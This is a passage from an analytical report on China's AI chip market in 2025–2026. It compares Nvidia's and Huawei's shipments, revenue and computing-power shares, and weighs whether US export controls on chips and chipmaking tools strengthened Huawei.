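| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 (3%) | 4% |
| All suppliers | about 4 million | about 2 million |

Nvidia's 678,000 was 34 per cent of the 2026 total, which was therefore about 1,994,000. Huawei's 28 per cent share would be about 560,000, which is close to the 572,000 that IDC counted, and rounding explains the difference.

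Nvidia's shipments were 44 per cent lower than a year earlier, which implies that they fell by more than 500,000 from about 1.2 million accelerators in the first half of 2025. Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 by at most about 270,000, equal to about half of Nvidia's loss. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks increased their shipments, so Huawei was not the only company to benefit.

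### What the count includes

The figure of 678,000 accelerators shipped by Nvidia is hard to reconcile with the statement that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the market. The same problem arises in the second half of 2025, when IDC's figures imply that Nvidia shipped about a million accelerators, although its licensed H20 sales were about 5,000 cards.

IDC counts both GPUs and other accelerators. Chinese companies dominate the second group, which reached 1.016 million units in the first half of 2026 and overtook GPUs, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). But the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) pointed out in *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) that IDC did not specify which products make up Nvidia's share, or whether they include the B200 and B300, which Nvidia may not sell to China without a licence.

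IDC's figures may include old stock. Nvidia records revenue when it ships to a distributor or server maker, but IDC may count a card later, when a finished server reaches its user, so H20s sold before April 2025 could appear in later figures. Those H20s can hardly account for most of the later shipments, though. IDC's figures put Nvidia's shipments from July 2025 to June 2026 at about 1.7 million. At $12,000 each, that many H20s would have cost $20 billion, most of Nvidia's Chinese revenue from all products in fiscal 2025, and customers had already installed many of the H20s bought that year.

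Smuggling probably also contributes something. The Associated Press mentioned several recent cases, and Nvidia would record such chips as sales to the first buyer's country. But smuggling 678,000 B300s would be very hard to hide. At $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes, they would be worth $27 billion, and they would make up almost a quarter of the accelerators that Epoch AI expected Nvidia to make in half a year.

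Cheaper cards that fall below the limits in the US rules more likely account for most of the count. Companies can put graphics cards designed for gaming or workstations into servers and run AI models on them, and Nvidia reports revenue from those cards separately from its data-centre business. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when the US introduced the licence rule, so about $15 billion of its $19.7 billion in Chinese revenue for fiscal 2026 came from other products, which could include these cards. If so, Nvidia can still lead IDC's count while being shut out of the market for powerful data-centre chips.

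### Units, revenue and computing power

Other firms estimate a much lower share for Nvidia. According to the Associated Press, Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated that Nvidia and Huawei each had about 40 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, and forecast about 8 per cent for Nvidia and 50 per cent for Huawei in 2026. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* that TrendForce, which measures the market for AI servers, expected the combined share of all foreign suppliers to fall from 34 per cent to 21 per cent. IDC's 55 per cent for Nvidia alone in 2025 is far above TrendForce's figure for all foreign suppliers, so the two firms must be measuring different things.

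A count of units gives a cheap card the same weight as an expensive one. Bernstein's 8 per cent and IDC's 34 per cent could both be correct if the first is Nvidia's share of revenue, the second is its share of units, and its average price in China is about a sixth of its rivals'. That would fit a business made up mostly of graphics cards, though the Associated Press did not report how Bernstein measured the market.

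Shares of computing power can differ even more. If all of Huawei's 572,000 chips were 910Cs and all of Nvidia's 678,000 were H20s, Huawei would have supplied about 4.4 times as much peak 16-bit arithmetic as Nvidia, though Nvidia would still have supplied almost 50% more memory bandwidth. If Nvidia's chips were all B200s instead, Nvidia would have supplied 3.8 times as much peak 16-bit arithmetic as Huawei. Neither mix is realistic, but IDC's unit shares are compatible with a large lead in computing power for either company.

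Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese suppliers had passed 50 per cent of the Chinese market by July 2026, but Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Worldwide, Huawei supplies only a small fraction of the computing power that Nvidia does, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concluded that Huawei was falling further behind.

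### The claims of Xu and Huang

In September 2026 Huawei's Eric Xu claimed that the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China. If he meant units, IDC's figures for the first half of the year contradict him, because Nvidia shipped 19 per cent more than Huawei. But he may have been right about the months just before he spoke, since Nvidia's shipments had fallen by about a third from the previous half-year while Huawei's had grown by at least 12 per cent. If both trends continued, Huawei would have overtaken Nvidia soon after June. Huawei was probably already ahead in revenue from data-centre chips.

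Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia had held about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the export controls. This is a credible starting point, since Potkin reported a share of more than 90 per cent in 2023. Huang also complained repeatedly that US policy had forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. The $50 billion is his estimate of what the market could be worth annually, about twice the most Nvidia has ever earned from Chinese customers in a year. He named only Huawei, although other Chinese companies supplied at least 19 per cent of the accelerators in IDC's latest count. As in 2023, he had an interest in talking up Huawei.

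Neither man's claim shows which chips Chinese customers would choose if they could buy both freely. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. In a shortage, Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes, even to customers who would prefer Nvidia's chips, so its sales depend heavily on how many chips it can produce.

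### Ascend sales outside China

Huawei appears to have sold few Ascend chips abroad. When Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department gave Congress his low estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, he expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China. IDC later counted about as many shipments within China as Epoch AI estimates Huawei made, which supports him on that point. Both figures are rough, so Huawei may have exported some chips, but not a large number.

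In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but her office withdrew the statement within days. Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia. Nvidia warned in its fiscal 2026 report that its absence from China was helping competitors build up the customers and developers they need to challenge it worldwide. Huawei's accelerators had yet to achieve significant sales outside China.

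## Whether US export controls strengthened Huawei

US export controls on Nvidia's chips helped Huawei sell its own chips in China by keeping out its strongest rival. Other controls, on manufacturing tools, foreign factories and memory, limited how many chips Huawei could make and how good they could be. As a result, Huawei gained market share in China, but the country has less computing power than it would have had without the controls.

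### How the two kinds of rule affect Huawei

US export controls limit which Nvidia chips Huawei's potential customers can buy. A Chinese company that cannot buy the Nvidia chip it wants can buy a weaker one, rent Nvidia chips through a cloud service, look for smuggled chips or order from a Chinese supplier. Each order Huawei wins helps fund the design of its next chip. The customer's engineers also have to adapt their programs to Huawei's CANN software, and once they have done so, a second order of Huawei's Ascend chips is easier to justify.

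The rules on manufacturing limit what Huawei can deliver to those customers, however much they order. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, told the US Senate in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) that SMIC ordered a machine for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest circuits, in April 2018, but export controls prevented it from getting one. Other rules stop TSMC from making Ascend dies and foreign companies from selling HBM to China.

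Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's output in 2026 would equal 880,000 H100s in peak arithmetic performance. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a case in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in a year. An H200 has about the same peak arithmetic performance as an H100. The table combines these figures to give a rough picture of the effects together, ignoring all other suppliers. Computing power is in millions of H100 equivalents.

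| Assumption for one year | From Nvidia | From Huawei | Total for China | Huawei's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells nothing | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 100% |
| Nvidia sells 3 million H200s; Huawei sells all it makes | 3.00 | 0.88 | 3.88 | 23% |
| Nvidia sells 3 million H200s; Huawei sells half of what it makes | 3.00 | 0.44 | 3.44 | 13% |

China has the least computing power when Huawei has the whole market. Even if competition from Nvidia stopped Huawei from selling any AI chips, China would gain computing power as long as it bought more than 880,000 H200s.

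The table covers only one year, though, and Nvidia's argument depends on a longer-term effect. If Huawei lost customers for several years, it would have less money and fewer developers, and its chips might improve more slowly.

### Nvidia's warnings to investors

Nvidia made the argument, without naming Huawei, in two passages on the risks to its business in its 2024 annual report (pages 25 to 27). It wrote that licensing made its technical support before and after a sale more cumbersome and less certain, which would encourage customers in China to look for alternatives, including suppliers based in China, Europe and Israel. It also wrote that the mere possibility of further controls had already reduced demand for its products and benefited competitors whose products the US was less likely to restrict.

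The possibility of future controls gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. A company that builds data centres over several years takes a risk if it relies on a supplier whose next chip may need a licence, even if the current one is legal and better than the alternatives. Baidu's early order of Huawei's Ascend chips fits this reasoning, and the later US restriction on the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, showed that such caution was justified.

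Nvidia also warned that customers outside China might design American chips out of their products to avoid the trouble of complying with the controls, and that the controls might attract investment to foreign competitors. According to the report, the controls had already encouraged some governments to ask Nvidia's customers to buy from its competitors.

In 2024, Nvidia wrote that the licensing requirements "may benefit" some competitors. Two years later, in its fiscal 2026 report, it wrote that the requirements had already benefited them. It also wrote that its exclusion from China had helped these competitors attract developers and challenge it worldwide.

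Companies write risk factors to warn investors and to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they have reason to include risks that may never occur. Nvidia also has reason to stress the harm from export controls, because it would earn more if they were looser. But a company takes a legal risk if it misstates what has already happened, so Nvidia's statements about past harm deserve more weight than its many statements about what may happen.

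The sales figures support Nvidia's claim about customers. Its claim about developers also has some evidence behind it, since DeepSeek has released tools for programming Ascend chips and MiniMax designed a model to suit the 950DT. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* describes a wider shift, in which Chinese companies that once preferred American chips increasingly design products for Chinese ones. Nvidia's claim that competitors are mounting a worldwide challenge is weaker, because Huawei has sold few accelerators abroad.

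### The case for restricting sales

McGuire argues that Huawei is too small to replace the chips the US withholds. He multiplied the total processing performance of each company's chips, taken from their published roadmaps, by the number he expected each company to make. For Huawei he used a middle estimate and a deliberately high one. Under the high estimate, Huawei would produce about 5 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. He calculated that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's chip production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's total.

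McGuire's middle estimate of Huawei's 2025 output, 400,000 chips, was much too low, even though he published it in December 2025. He described his high estimate of 800,000 as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI later settled on 800,000, as did *Secure Line Readout* (2026), published by the Washington advocacy group FDD Action. McGuire's conclusion still holds because the gap is so wide. Epoch AI's comparison for 2026 comes close to his high case.

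McGuire also calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than it could make in a year until 2028 or 2029. This follows from his assumptions. In his high case, Huawei makes 4 million Ascend 950s in 2027. Each has a total processing performance of 8,000, compared with 15,832 for an H200, so together they would equal about 2 million H200s.

The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, reached a similar result for the January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales. It estimated that the rule could allow exports equivalent to 2.3 million H200s, roughly twice the computing power that Chinese factories could produce that year (CNAS, 2026). Neither calculation predicts how many chips China would buy.

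Chinese companies have said they need more chips. Allen quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as saying in July 2024 that the company's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips and had never been money. Liang has also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results. In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources the most severe problem. Neither man had an obvious reason to exaggerate, since such complaints encourage Washington to keep the rules.

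The people who defend the controls have their own interests. ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* notes that McGuire worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, whose administration wrote the 2022 and 2023 rules. Allen worked on AI strategy at the Defense Department. But McGuire's main inputs are public, so a sceptical reader can replace his assumptions, as in the comparison with Epoch AI.

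Critics of the limits on chip sales often support the limits on chipmaking equipment. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that wants fewer limits on chip exports, argued that broad bans were speeding up China's rise. But ITIF (2025) also urged the US to keep its joint restrictions with Japan and the Netherlands on chipmaking equipment, which it considered far more effective. There is therefore more disagreement over whether Nvidia should be allowed to sell in China than over whether SMIC should be allowed to buy EUV machines.

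### Would China stay dependent on Nvidia?

Jensen Huang's answer to McGuire and Allen is that Chinese customers who buy American chips come to depend on American technology, while bans force Chinese rivals to innovate. He repeated the argument to members of Congress on 1 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Two days later, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told a Senate committee that America was best served when the world's AI infrastructure ran on American technology. He also accepted that the US should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country.

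The dependence comes mostly from software. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) describes how CUDA attracts developers, whose new algorithms open up new markets. This puts more Nvidia chips into use, which attracts more developers. Nvidia says more than 7.5 million developers use CUDA and the company's other tools. Chinese programmers add to Nvidia's advantage when they write for CUDA, but if they have to write for Huawei's CANN, they help fill the biggest gap in Huawei's product, which US limits on factories and memory do not prevent.

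This is the most convincing part of Nvidia's case, but it assumes that Beijing would accept the dependence. Allen thinks no US policy could persuade China to do so. If the US offered to sell China nuclear submarines, he says, China would buy them and copy the technology while continuing to pay for its own submarine industry.

The comparison with submarines oversimplifies, because a government alone decides which submarines to buy, while thousands of companies and programmers choose AI chips. Those in China overwhelmingly chose Nvidia while they could. Huawei still launched its Ascend chips and CANN software, but Nvidia's dominance kept Huawei's sales of them small.

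Huang weakened his own argument in May 2026 by saying that China had "all the chips they need" and therefore did not need Nvidia's, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*. If he was right, lifting the restrictions would not win Nvidia back many customers or make them dependent on its chips. Eric Xu has admitted that Huawei cannot make enough chips for China, which suggests that Huang was wrong. But if chips are scarce, new Nvidia chips would mostly add to the Ascend chips in China rather than replace them, which is what McGuire fears.

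### Beijing's own push for self-reliance

China was trying to replace foreign chips long before the October 2022 rules. The government set targets for the chip industry in its Made in China 2025 plan, published in 2015. At about the time Huawei launched the first Ascend 910, in 2019, the Communist Party's Central Office ordered government agencies and many state-owned companies to stop using foreign technology within three years, and Huawei was preparing to supply them.

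But earlier American actions had strengthened this policy. In April 2018 the US imposed controls on ZTE, a Chinese maker of telephone equipment, and Allen describes the effect on Chinese leaders and companies as massive. The following year the memory manufacturer YMTC began replacing American equipment and parts, and more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers worked on the project full-time. No significant US controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it feared future ones. Nvidia later described its Chinese customers as having a similar motive.

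Huawei has since helped lead the effort. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China more than 70 per cent self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

Allen accepts that the controls increased China's desire to replace American technology but doubts that they helped it do so faster. As evidence, he cites a September 2024 Bernstein analysis, which found that China would probably beat its 2025 targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen argues that progress depended on how difficult each technology was, and that the US had not applied its strictest controls where China advanced most. He adds that China came to dominate solar cells and advanced rapidly in electric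 cars without any American export controls to provoke it. These comparisons show that China can catch up without controls, but not how fast Huawei would have done so, and Allen himself warns against relying on such examples.

Beijing's behaviour since 2025 is stronger evidence against the claim that Washington alone created Huawei's market. Chinese officials discouraged purchases of the H20 after the US licensed it. McGuire thought this was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips. If so, China should have welcomed the H200 when President Trump agreed to its sale in December 2025. But by then Beijing had switched to promoting domestic chips, according to the Associated Press's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026).

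Washington later approved many sales. A House committee put the total at nearly 900,000 AI chips in six months, according to a November 2026 Reuters headline listed by CFR. That month Nvidia announced that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips to China, which suggests that it had shipped some before. Yet its forecasts had still left out Chinese data centres. Chinese policy therefore accounts for at least some of Huawei's gains since mid-2025.

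Nvidia could reply that Beijing was able to reject its chips only because years of restrictions had given Huawei customers and experience. That is plausible, but Huawei's dies from TSMC and its stockpile of foreign memory also helped give Beijing an alternative.

### Huawei without the controls

Huang and Allen disagree about how Huawei would have fared without the controls. Huang told the Associated Press that Nvidia was "competing just fine" in China before they began, which implies that Huawei would have remained small. Allen said in August 2025 that Huawei would be a "much more significant threat to Nvidia" if the US had never put it on the Entity List or imposed other controls, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

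They are removing different rules. Huang has in mind the limits on Nvidia's sales, while Allen also removes the ones that cut Huawei off from TSMC and SMIC from EUV machines. Both could be right:

| Rules removed | Huawei's sales in China | Huawei's chips | China's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on Nvidia's sales only | Lower | Much the same at first, perhaps worse later | Much higher |
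| Limits on manufacturing and memory only | Higher | Better | Higher |
| Both | Uncertain | Better | Highest |

The evidence on manufacturing is fairly strong, because Huawei has had access to TSMC, lost it, partly regained it and lost it again. While TSMC was legally making its chips, Huawei kept up with the leaders. It launched a 7-nanometre phone processor in 2018, weeks after Apple. Its Ascend 910 came out about a year before the A100, Nvidia's first 7-nanometre accelerator, and was slightly faster on paper.

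After the US cut Huawei off in 2020, Ascend fell well behind Nvidia's best chips. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. At two dies per chip, that would be enough for almost 1.5 million 910Cs, more than Huawei is thought to have made in 2025. After this supply ended, Huawei's next chips were weaker. Huawei's designers were good enough to compete with Nvidia, but they were held back mainly by limited access to advanced factories. Feith (2026), a former US official, likewise told the Senate that the controls were a significant reason Chinese chips were falling further behind.

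The evidence is less clear on whether the limits on Nvidia's sales strengthened Huawei. Nvidia's sales in China grew while the H20 was freely available and later fell as Huawei's rose, which is consistent with Huang's argument. But Chinese officials began discouraging purchases only a few months after the US restricted the chip, so we cannot separate the effects of the two governments' policies using sales figures. The Ascend 910 briefly matched the A100, but Huawei lost TSMC as its chip manufacturer the year the A100 came out, so that period does not show whether Huawei could have won customers from Nvidia in open competition.

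No study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate how much the controls increased Huawei's sales or reduced its output. McGuire and CNAS instead calculated computing power under assumed production and exports. In April 2024, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied how export controls affected American suppliers. It found significant costs for the companies that make the protected technologies, according to Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence*.

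The longer-term effect depends on how long the manufacturing limits hold. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, which is more pessimistic than Allen, argues that China has already shown that controls will not stop it from innovating in the long run. Huawei's networking and software support that view better than its production does. For now, Huawei can make enough chips to meet only some of the demand that Nvidia left behind. If SMIC obtains or develops better tools and CXMT learns to make HBM in quantity, Huawei will be able to supply far more of the customers it gained while Nvidia was shut out. Many of them will by then have software that runs on Ascend.
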